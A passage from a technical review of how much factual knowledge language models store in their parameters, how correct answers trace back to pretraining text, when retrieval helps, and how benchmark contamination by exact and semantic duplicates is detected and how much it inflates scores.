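The amount of text is the main reason for caution about applying these results to open-domain questions. DPR's copy of Wikipedia has about 2.1 billion words, more than a thousand times as many as QuALITY. Generating 350 words for each of those words would produce over 700 billion. A large developer could do this, but it is an expensive way to add facts that a search index can store unchanged. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, still describes learning from small, specialised collections after pretraining as highly data-inefficient.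 The amount of generated text needed may be falling, as *DKL* (2026) reports nearly its best results with generated questions and answers only half as long as the original documents.

Gains at the scale of Wikipedia have so far been modest. The method in *From Lookups to Lessons* adds a 1.5-billion-parameter memory to Mistral-7B and trains it on English Wikipedia. Average exact match on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions rose only from 30.0% to 30.6%. Mistral had probably seen most of Wikipedia already, so there was less to gain than with obscure documents.

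Keyword retrieval did worse in that experiment, lowering the average to 24.5%, so a closed-book model can beat a poor retrieval system even on standard tests. Part of the loss may come from how the model worded its answers or when it stopped writing, because it assigned the reference answers a higher probability when it was given the passages.

None of the studies with Llama, Qwen or Mistral reports separate scores for repeated and new questions, so they do not show whether better training closes the gap between the two on Natural Questions. Their results are still evidence against treating T5's 9.4% as a limit on what a model can store in its parameters. BART's results with PAQ suggest that fine-tuning on a narrow set of questions can by itself widen the gap considerably.

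## Tracing correct answers back to pretraining text

Developers rarely fine-tune current models on the training questions of a single dataset. Instead, they put a few example questions in the prompt, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, or ask the question without examples. A model tested this way has not been fine-tuned on thousands of similar questions, so the overlap that matters is between the test questions and the model's pretraining text.

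Pretraining text can supply an answer by stating the fact, as a biography of Dante does for the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The text may also contain the test question itself and its answer, for instance on a quiz website. Like a question-answer pair memorised during fine-tuning, such a copy helps the model only with that question, so a correct answer to it is a poor guide to what else the model has learned.

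Biographies and quiz pages are hard to separate in practice, because a search for documents that mention both Dante and Florence returns both. Telling them apart requires a further search for the wording of the question.

### Frequent facts and rare ones

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many pretraining documents were relevant to each question in Natural Questions and TriviaQA. An entity linker recorded the people, places and things in each document, taking about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text. The researchers counted a document as relevant to a question if it contained both the main entity in the answer and the entity in the question that appeared with it most often.

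These counts are rough. When the researchers read documents that the method had selected for 300 TriviaQA questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. They dropped questions for which the method found no relevant documents, since a count of zero usually meant that the entity linker had made an error.

Even so, the document counts predicted accuracy well. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions with 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as the version with 560 million parameters.

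Questions about rare facts might be harder for other reasons, so Kandpal and colleagues also changed the pretraining text. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, the web collection used for T5. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every relevant document for those questions, and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had few, most of which the first model had already got wrong.

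This is good evidence that the documents caused the correct answers. However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which would have made it slightly worse at everything. The experiment also does not show whether the model learned from statements of the fact or from copies of the question, because deleting every page that mentions both Dante and Florence deletes the quiz pages too.

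Most companies do not publish their pretraining text, so in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used the monthly Wikipedia page views of a question's subject to estimate how often people write about it. Natural Questions is mostly about popular subjects, so they built PopQA, 14,000 questions generated from a database of facts about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly without documents, and GPT-Neo, an open model with 20 billion parameters, answered 25%.

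The popularity of a question's subject predicted whether a model answered correctly, and more strongly for larger models. The correlation was about 0.4 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. Questions about which country something is in were an exception. Models did well on these even when the subject was obscure, probably because they could often guess the country from the name.

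### Searching everything a model has read

Page views and pairs of names are indirect measures. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, looked for the answers themselves in the pretraining text of nanochat, a family of small open models released by Andrej Karpathy. The models learned from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of about 97 million educational web pages. For each of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions and 10,570 questions from SQuAD, the search had three steps:

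1. A BM25 keyword search returned the 100 best-matching pages.
2. A program kept the pages that contained a reference answer.
3. A language model, Qwen3-8B, read up to 256 words on either side of the answer and judged whether the text really answered the question.

A question counts as supported if at least one page passes all three steps. The last step removes coincidental matches. For "Who won last year's NCAA women's basketball?", with the reference answer South Carolina, the search found a page about a team that had lost to South Carolina. The share of Natural Questions items with a matching page was 73.9% after the second step and 66.2% after the third. The final figure for SQuAD was 70.9%.

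When given no documents, the 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat correctly answered only 0.8% of the unsupported Natural Questions items and 1.5% of the unsupported SQuAD items. The next table gives exact-match scores on the supported questions, as ranges over several versions of each model. The FineWeb passage consists of about 200 words surrounding the answer on a page in the pretraining text.

| Parameters | Natural Questions, closed-book | Natural Questions, FineWeb passage | SQuAD, closed-book | SQuAD, FineWeb passage | SQuAD, original passage |
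|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 0.3–0.4 | 2.1–2.8 | 0.3–0.5 | 1.6–2.2 | 4.2–8.6 |
| 1.9 billion | 19.6–19.8 | 46.8–51.6 | 11.4–12.2 | 46.5–48.3 | 67.2–68.6 |
| 2.2 billion | 23.9–25.0 | 47.9–50.3 | 14.1–16.7 | 47.6–51.2 | 67.0–72.1 |

When these scores are weighted by group size, about 98% of the 1.9-billion-parameter model's correct answers on Natural Questions are to supported questions, so nearly all of them have an identifiable source in its pretraining text. The model still misses about four out of five questions whose answers appear in that text.

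The score of 0.8% is partly a product of the method. A question with an oddly worded reference answer is likely to fail the second step, because few web pages will use the same wording. A model is unlikely to produce that wording either, so the question will probably count as both unsupported and wrong, whatever the model has learned. The search also stops at 100 pages, so some unsupported questions may have an answer beyond that point. The low score suggests that the model learned few of those answers.

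Gu and colleagues then grouped the supported questions by the number of pages that passed the third step. For the two larger model sizes, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 pages as on those with one to five. The smallest models showed no such increase because they could answer almost none of the questions. Some of the increase may come from mistakes by Qwen3-8B. A question with only one page is actually unsupported if Qwen3-8B misjudged that page, whereas a question with 50 pages is still supported if a few of them were misjudged.

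Giving the model a passage with the answer made accuracy depend less on frequency, especially on SQuAD. But in one version of the 1.9-billion-parameter model, a single irrelevant passage lowered accuracy on supported Natural Questions items from 22.6% to 19.4%, with another language model judging the answers.

### An advantage that remains with the passage in hand

Reading a passage reduces the dependence on pretraining but does not remove it. Even with the original SQuAD paragraph in the prompt, the best nanochat models reached 72.1% exact match on supported questions and 61.0% on unsupported ones.

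| Model, given the original passage | Scoring | Supported | Unsupported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 billion parameters | Exact match | 72.1 | 61.0 | 11.1 |
| 2.2 billion parameters | Model judge | 77.9 | 73.7 | 4.2 |
| 1.9 billion parameters | Exact match | 67.2 | 55.4 | 11.8 |
| 1.9 billion parameters | Model judge | 73.6 | 68.8 | 4.8 |
| 561 million parameters | Exact match | 8.6 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
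| 561 million parameters | Model judge | 8.1 | 6.8 | 1.3 |

The 11-point difference shrinks to 4.2 points when a language model marks the answers and accepts other wordings, as one would expect if the unsupported group contains many questions with awkward reference answers. The remaining difference is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gu and colleagues conclude that stored knowledge and supplied text complement each other. This is plausible, since the reader in Atlas also used memorised text when it was given the correct passages. But the answers to supported questions may instead be easier to find in the supplied text, since a detail that no other web page mentions may also be harder to pick out of its SQuAD paragraph.

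Kandpal and colleagues found evidence against a simple version of this idea. Human annotators who could see the Wikipedia page were most accurate on the Natural Questions items with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern when given a paragraph containing the answer. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that questions about rare things tend to ask for simple facts and that the Wikipedia articles on them are shorter. If so, questions about well-documented facts are, if anything, harder to answer from a text. But this study compares questions that have many relevant documents with questions that have few, on Natural Questions, while NanoKnow compares questions that have some with questions that have none, on SQuAD.

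The smallest nanochat models offer another check because they stored almost no answers and so have little knowledge to add to the passage. One still did slightly better on supported questions, 8.1% to 6.8% by the model judge, which suggests that those questions are easier. Another showed no advantage, at 5.2% to 5.4%. These models are too poor at reading passages for their scores to be conclusive. A better test would train the same model with and without the supporting pages, then ask both versions the same questions with the passage in the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues did this kind of retraining but tested the resulting model only without documents.

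### Documents as a substitute for pretraining

Retrieval helps most with facts that rarely appear in pretraining text. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models three Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search, accuracy rose for facts of every frequency, but especially for rare ones. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters and one retrieved paragraph was more accurate than GPT-3 was without retrieval.

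Retrieval can lower accuracy on questions about popular subjects. Mallen and colleagues found that adding a retrieved paragraph corrected GPT-3's answers to 17% of PopQA questions but caused errors on another 10% that it had answered correctly on its own. The paragraph contained the answer for 88% of the first group and 14% of the second. They therefore set a popularity threshold for each type of question and retrieved documents only for subjects below it. The best version, which also had GPT-3 write its own background text for the popular subjects, reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points higher than the best method that treated all questions alike.

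These experiments used models that had already been trained on different text. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then let each model retrieve five passages from a store of text from the same collection. Depending on the test, the store held either text the model was not trained on or part of its pretraining text.

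Their main measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. If N is the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens and R the number of tokens in the store, the reduction in perplexity from retrieval is approximately

C · (N / 10⁹)^(−δ) · (D / 10N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + η · R / 10⁹)

where the other letters are constants fitted separately for each test. For Natural Questions, δ is 0.60 and ζ is 0.26. A model one tenth the size therefore gains about four times as much from retrieval, if both have the same amount of pretraining per parameter. Ten times as much pretraining per parameter cuts the gain by nearly half.

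Even a small store, with one token per parameter, typically gave 91% of the largest gain observed. For the smallest model, that is a random sample of just 30 million tokens, which can contain the answers to very few questions. Part of the improvement in perplexity probably comes from related names and phrasing in the passages, which make the answer easier to predict without stating it.

In models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving text the model had already been trained on gave 72% to 92% of the gain from retrieving unseen text. Much of the benefit of retrieval in this experiment therefore came from giving the model its own pretraining text again. Training on a text evidently does not guarantee that a model can use it later.

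Lower perplexity does not necessarily mean more correct answers. On six multiple-choice tests, retrieval raised accuracy more for larger and more heavily pretrained models than for smaller ones, although it usually improves perplexity more for smaller models. A small model may raise the probability of the right answer without ranking it above the wrong ones. On Natural Questions, exact-match scores barely varied between models, so Singh and colleagues could not fit a curve for accuracy.

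### Closed-book scores of recent open models

*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) reports the closed-book accuracy of six open models on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions from OpenAI.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.8 | 36.7 | 18.5 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 5.7 |
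| Qwen3-4B | 52.3 | 24.8 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.8 | 33.2 | 18.9 | 2.0 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 68.6 | 33.6 | 26.5 | 2.2 |

The four tests have the same order of difficulty for every model. Llama-3.1-8B gets about 94% of SimpleQA wrong, but a developer who looked only at TriviaQA would conclude that it can do without documents. Size is a poor predictor of accuracy across model families, as the 8-billion-parameter Llama beats both larger models on all four tests.

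These scores are hard to compare with T5's 36.6% on Natural Questions. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B scores only 17.2% on Natural Questions and 65.3% on TriviaQA under strict exact-match marking. The stricter marking probably accounts for much of the difference from the table, although the paper also tested the base model rather than the instruction-tuned version. The drop is far larger on Natural Questions, which accepts few wordings of each answer.

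A comparison within one study avoids this problem. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 500 questions from each dataset.

| Dataset | Closed-book | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 33–39 | 61–75 |
| TriviaQA | 62–70 | 77–90 |
| SQuAD | 24–32 | 77–94 |

Documents still raise scores on Natural Questions by 22 to 39 points, depending on the model. The gain would be smaller with a real search system, which can miss the answer, because Jin and colleagues made sure that one of the passages contained it.

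### Rare facts and larger models

In 2022 it seemed that larger models would not solve the problem of rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, matching humans or a strong retrieval system would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times as many as BLOOM-176B has. On the least popular PopQA questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. More text did not look promising either, because mostly the same facts were common or rare in each of the collections Kandpal and colleagues examined.

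Such a long extrapolation depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, sorted 1,400 factual questions into seven levels of obscurity and modelled accuracy at level *i* as an S-shaped function of the number of parameters N:

Tᵢ(N) = Lᵢ / (1 + exp(−kᵢ · (log N − mᵢ)))

Lᵢ is the highest accuracy that models reach at that level, kᵢ is the steepness of the rise, and mᵢ is the value of log N at which accuracy reaches half its maximum. For obscure facts, mᵢ is large, so small models are on the flat early part of the curve, where increasing their size seems to improve accuracy little. A straight line fitted there would greatly overestimate the model size needed.

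Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, overall accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size, which explained 91% of the variation. Scale therefore helps with rare facts, but even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Better training has made small models much stronger at reasoning but, judging by Li's results, has not helped them store more facts.

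Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Predictable Confabulations* how much larger a model must be to do equally well on a rarer topic. They had models list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used software to check the details. In the Llama family, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across four families, a tenfold increase in the number of publications on a topic raised it by about 0.08. By these figures, a model needs to be only about 2.3 times as large to match its score on a topic with ten times as many publications. This is far more encouraging than the BLOOM extrapolation, but the task is easier because a model can choose the best-known works on an obscure topic.

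Storage may no longer be the main obstacle to answering questions about facts that appear in Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. To see whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text preceding the fact and had it complete the statement or answer a question about the fact. They then asked about the fact without the article, in different wordings and in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at that club.

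According to this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without a reasoning step they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least and most viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The recall figures cover only facts that the model had stored.

| | Least viewed | Most viewed | Difference |
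|---|---|---|---|
| Stored (%) | 94.5 | 99.5 | 5.0 |
| Recalled without reasoning (%) | 63.3 | 84.6 | 21.3 |
| Gain in recall from reasoning first (points) | 20.1 | 11.3 | – |

Letting the model reason before it answered narrowed the recall gap to about 12.5 points, even though the questions required no multi-step deduction. Calderon and colleagues argue that the apparent gaps in models' knowledge in earlier work were often failures to recall what the models had stored. BART had the same problem on a small scale, since it could recite passages but not answer questions about them.

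The test for storage may overcount stored facts, because about 100 words of the original article could help a model work out an answer it would not otherwise produce. Wikipedia's least viewed pages are also better documented than the researchers in Li's hardest questions. A model may have nothing stored about such researchers, and longer reasoning cannot replace a document that contains the answer. Among facts the reasoning-trained models could not recall directly, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of those they had stored but at most 20% of those they had not.

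## Finding test items in training data and measuring their effect on scores

Lewis and colleagues found repeated questions by having people read short lists of similar training questions. Pretraining text is far too large to check this way, so developers use automatic methods to check for contamination. The table lists the main methods and the threshold or criterion each uses.

| Method | What it compares | Threshold or criterion | What it misses |
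|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences | Wording of the test item and of the training text | 13 words in a row | Paraphrases and very short questions |
| Substring match | The same, character by character | 50 characters in a row | Paraphrases |
| Embedding similarity | Vectors that represent the meaning of each text | Cosine similarity of 0.8 | Duplicates with a different setting or format |
| Model judge | A test item and a training item, side by side | A yes-or-no verdict | Pairs that no earlier search picked out |
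| Membership test | The trained model's probabilities for the test item | A cut-off set with items of known status | Items the model saw only a few times |
| Reworded or new test | Scores on two versions of a test | A clear drop in score | Contamination that helps with both versions |

The first four methods require access to the training data. The last two require access only to the model, although a membership test also needs the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

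### How a paraphrase escapes word matching

A word-sequence filter flags a training document if it contains a run of *n* consecutive words from a test item. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. A long run rarely matches by accident, but changing one word can prevent a match. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked up the filters developers had disclosed for nine models. The runs ranged from 10 to 20 words. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned comparing meaning, and it did not explain how.

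A filter that looks for shared 13-word sequences can miss a repeated question when the wording changes. In Natural Questions, the test question "who led the conquest of the incas in south america" repeats the training question "conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru", and the answer to both is Francisco Pizarro. Both questions are shorter than 13 words, so the filter cannot match them. They do not share even two consecutive words, and the longest string of characters they have in common is "the inca". A filter loose enough to match them would also flag a large part of the web.

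Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, used a more sensitive filter for a small language model from the carmaker Xpeng. They indexed every run of five words in the test questions and gave rare runs more weight. For each training document that shared enough of these runs with a question, they calculated

score = 0.75 × (overlap in question wording) + 0.25 × (overlap in answer wording)

They counted the question as contaminated if the score was at least 0.8 or if the overlap in answer wording alone was at least 0.5, and they checked borderline cases by hand. This filter would also miss the Pizarro pair. Its answers are identical, but its questions share no five-word sequence, so the pair would never reach the step that compares answers.

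### Comparing meaning

An embedding model turns each text into a vector, much as DPR's encoders do. The usual measure of how close two vectors *u* and *v* are is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This can connect "conquest" with "defeated", but it also gives high scores to different questions about the same subject. Among the closest matches that Spiesberger and colleagues examined, almost none with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of those above 0.8. Many duplicates also fell between these two levels, so any single threshold either misses some duplicates or lets in false matches.

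Developers therefore use embeddings to find possible matches and another method to decide which ones count. The IronLLM team had a language model judge every pair with a similarity above 0.8, and people then checked its judgments. They did this only for the fine-tuning data and relied on word matching for the pretraining text, which is much larger. The computation required is a likely reason. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight H100 processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text, a small fraction of what a current model trains on.

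### Testing the model instead of its data

A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on than to similar new text. The simplest membership test averages the log-probabilities of the *T* tokens in a test item *x*:

score(x) = (1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Min-K%, a common variant, averages only the least probable tokens, because a text that was not in the training data is more likely to contain a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. A weakness of both versions is that a stock phrase gets a high score whether or not that particular document was in the training data.

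Checking how well these tests work requires a model whose training data is known exactly. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of such models on the same web text, but added items from standard benchmarks, including PopQA's factual questions, to the training data of one model in each pair. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the 8-billion-parameter pair to measure how often a membership test scores a planted question higher than one the model never saw. For PopQA questions, the simple average was right 55% of the time after one copy, 72% after 16, and 99.7% after 64 or 256, compared with 50% for guessing. A negative result therefore rules out heavy repetition but not a few copies. These were exact copies, and a test based on the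 probability of particular words is likely to do worse with paraphrases.

Rewording a test is another way to look for memorised text, since a model that has learned only the original wording should do worse on the new version. The comparison is fair only if both versions are equally difficult, which is hard to guarantee. The same problem arises with the slightly later EfficientQA questions.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, looked for contamination by checking whether models score higher on altered questions. They had a model pass 100 multiple-choice questions to a second copy of itself, either in full or in several versions with details deleted, wording changed and irrelevant text added. Several models scored higher with the altered versions, which the researchers attribute to fragments that together trigger a memory of the original.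 This is weak evidence of contamination, because several versions may just give the model more chances to understand the question, and with only 100 questions, differences of a few points can easily be chance.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for duplicates of programming problems. They searched all of its fine-tuning data and a random 1% of its pretraining text. The problems came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and CodeForces, a set of harder problems from programming competitions.

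Gemini 3 Flash compared each problem with the 100 most similar items from each of five training datasets and classified each item as a duplicate or not. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the pairs that Flash had classified as duplicates. Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate.

The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because they searched so little of the pretraining text and the judge missed some true duplicates. When they checked the judge's answers against their own labels for 190 pairs, they found it had missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem.

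False matches could instead inflate the duplication figures. A problem counts as duplicated if the judge accepts any of its candidates, so even a small error rate can produce many false duplicates. If a judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting each unrelated candidate, about 99% of problems with 100 such candidates would have at least one false match (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The second judge should have removed many of these errors. They are also unlikely to explain the MBPP result, because the closest match alone was a duplicate for about 90% of those problems. On CodeForces, the first judge accepted none of the unrelated pairs in the check.

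The definition of a duplicate has a larger effect on the figures. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two items are different problems solved by the same algorithm. Only 10% and 19%, respectively, are ordinary paraphrases. One accepted match for an MBPP exercise on finding the volume of a sphere is a one-line function that does the same job in another programming language. Another pair is more doubtful. The test problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a string, and the training problem is to find the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. The same method solves both, but only if the solver thinks to count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. The rates would be lower under the stricter definition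 of question overlap used for the factual datasets.

The next table shows the percentage of the confirmed duplicate pairs that published filters would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50 characters) | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3 (13 words) | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3 (full procedure) | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

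No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. However, Olmo's developers had already filtered this data, which may have removed some of the easy-to-catch duplicates. The filters might remove a larger share from raw web text.

Filtering can also miss exact copies. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's last stage of training. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

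### Training on duplicates of half a test

Spiesberger and colleagues also trained models on duplicates they had made, because finding a duplicate does not show that it changed a score. They divided each test in half, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. When a test required step-by-step reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training items.

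Their main test was MuSR, a set of 250 long murder mysteries, each with two suspects. Its creators generated every story from a tree of facts and clues, so a program can write a new story from the same tree, either unchanged or with changes to branches that do not affect the answer. As a control for each test, the researchers chose a different test of a supposedly similar skill. The table shows accuracy in percent, with ranges where they tried several kinds of duplicate or source text.

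| Test (control) | Fine-tuning data | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | Similar text, no duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
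| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| | Similar text, no duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar text, no duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR. Memory of particular stories cannot explain the gain on the second half, because the model had seen no duplicates of those items. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that training on some items of a test helps with its other items but not with related tests.

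The paper acknowledges that its evidence for "shallow" is weak. Olmo 3 gets 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

It is also unclear how much of the gain on MuSR comes from duplicates. The comparison with similar text was meant to show this, but Olmo's data contains nothing like a MuSR story, so the "similar" text was not very similar. A better comparison would train on new MuSR stories that duplicate no test item. These might well have worked equally well, since duplicates of items in one half of the test are already new stories relative to the untouched half. The worked solutions mattered too. Accuracy rose to 86% or 87% when Opus 4.5 wrote them, but only to about 82% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini did.

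The results differ on the other two tests. On ZebraLogic, exact duplicates raised both halves, by 11.5 and 6.5 points, but semantic duplicates barely helped. Reordering the clues, replacing categories (such as colours with shapes) and paraphrasing together lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Olmo 3 had already trained on many of the puzzles in the "other half".

On MBPP, exact duplicates raised the score on the half of the test they duplicated by 17 points and on the other half by only 2. Semantic duplicates raised the score on the other half by 7 points, but each of those scores has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the gain could be chance. They also raised the score on the control, HumanEval, by almost 12 points, which shallow generalisation does not explain. The researchers had asked for solutions with a comment above each line of code explaining it, so the model may have become slightly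 better at programming in general.

### A dose closer to real training data

A training set made entirely of duplicates is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are in practice. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for an MBPP problem were true duplicates, which gives 4 in every 10,000 training items (0.4 × 0.001). They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 stories, and trained three models on the mixture ten times over. The table shows final accuracy in percent.

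| Model | Half of MuSR | Before | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Duplicated | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | Other | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Duplicated | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | Other | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Duplicated | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | Other | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

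Training on semantic duplicates of half the test items raised accuracy on the other half by 10 to 11 points compared with training without duplicates, a statistically significant difference for all three models. When trained on exact copies, the Qwen models memorised nearly every answer in the duplicated half. With semantic duplicates, they did only 3 to 5 points better on the duplicated half than on the other, so they mostly learned how to solve this kind of mystery.

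The result for Olmo is less certain than it looks from the final scores. After five passes through the data, the runs with and without duplicates scored about the same on the other half, at 56.5% and 57.4%. By the tenth pass, the run with duplicates had risen by 6 points and the run without them had fallen by 6, so the fall accounts for more than half of the final gap. Olmo also started at about 50%, the score expected from guessing between two suspects.

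The experiment may have used a higher rate of duplicates than is realistic for most tests. In Olmo's main fine-tuning set of 2 million examples, a rate of 4 in 10,000 would mean 800 duplicates of every MBPP problem. This is plausible for stock exercises, such as finding the volume of a sphere, but only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, and the search found no duplicates for MuSR. Because the experiment included duplicates of all 125 MuSR stories at once, MuSR-type stories made up 5% of its fine-tuning data.

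### Gains that deleting duplicates would not remove

The usual remedy for contamination is to delete the affected test items and score the rest. On MuSR, this would have left almost all of the score inflation in place. If an evaluator had found and deleted all 125 duplicated stories, the Olmo model trained on semantic duplicates would still have scored about 86% on the remaining stories, compared with 66% before that training. Because the full and cleaned tests would give almost the same score, the evaluator might conclude that contamination had no effect.

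The 86% score reflects a real improvement on MuSR mysteries, including ones the model had not seen, but it is misleading if readers take it as a measure of general reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that developers may reasonably try to include every common task in training, in which case this kind of learning is the goal. They reply that developers should then disclose that the test items resemble the training data.

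All of these tests involve reasoning or programming, where different items can be solved by the same method. Factual questions are different, because learning who conquered the Incas does not help a model name the actor who played Pink. Training on some factual questions can still teach a model the form of the answers or how to use facts it has stored, as the generated medical questions did in Han and colleagues' experiments.

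Wei and colleagues tested this more directly with pairs of *Hubble* models. In each pair, only one model had test items planted in its training data. They compared the two models on other items from the same tests, which neither had seen. The model with planted items did slightly better on PopQA. It did no better on most of the other tests, and its accuracy was lower on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading.

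Other evidence suggests that the gains can be small or negative. After BART was trained on PAQ, a final round of training on Natural Questions slightly lowered its scores on new questions. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) reports that language models trained on books containing test sentences assigned higher probability to those sentences and lower probability to other test sentences. Deleting the repeated items therefore probably removes most of the benefit of contamination for factual questions, but nobody has shown this with a large fine-tuned model.

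### Planting copies in pretraining

A few hundred duplicates have more influence in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because fine-tuning uses far less text. To measure the effect in pretraining, researchers have to train models from scratch with a known number of copies of test items, which is expensive. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), a study of machine translation, planted 1, 10 or 100 copies and cut the cost by 53.6% by starting its clean and contaminated runs from shared checkpoints. The *Hubble* team saved money by planting items from many tests in the same run, and confirmed with separate runs that the different kinds of planted text hardly affected one another.

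In their later study, Wei and colleagues used the *Hubble* models to simulate tests of 500 items, 30% of which the model had trained on. The table shows how many points higher the score was than that of the model that had seen none of the items.

| Copies of each planted item | PopQA | MMLU | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.6 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| 64 or 256 | 24.0 | 13.1 | 4.6 |

With a single copy, the error on MMLU was only 1.8 points.

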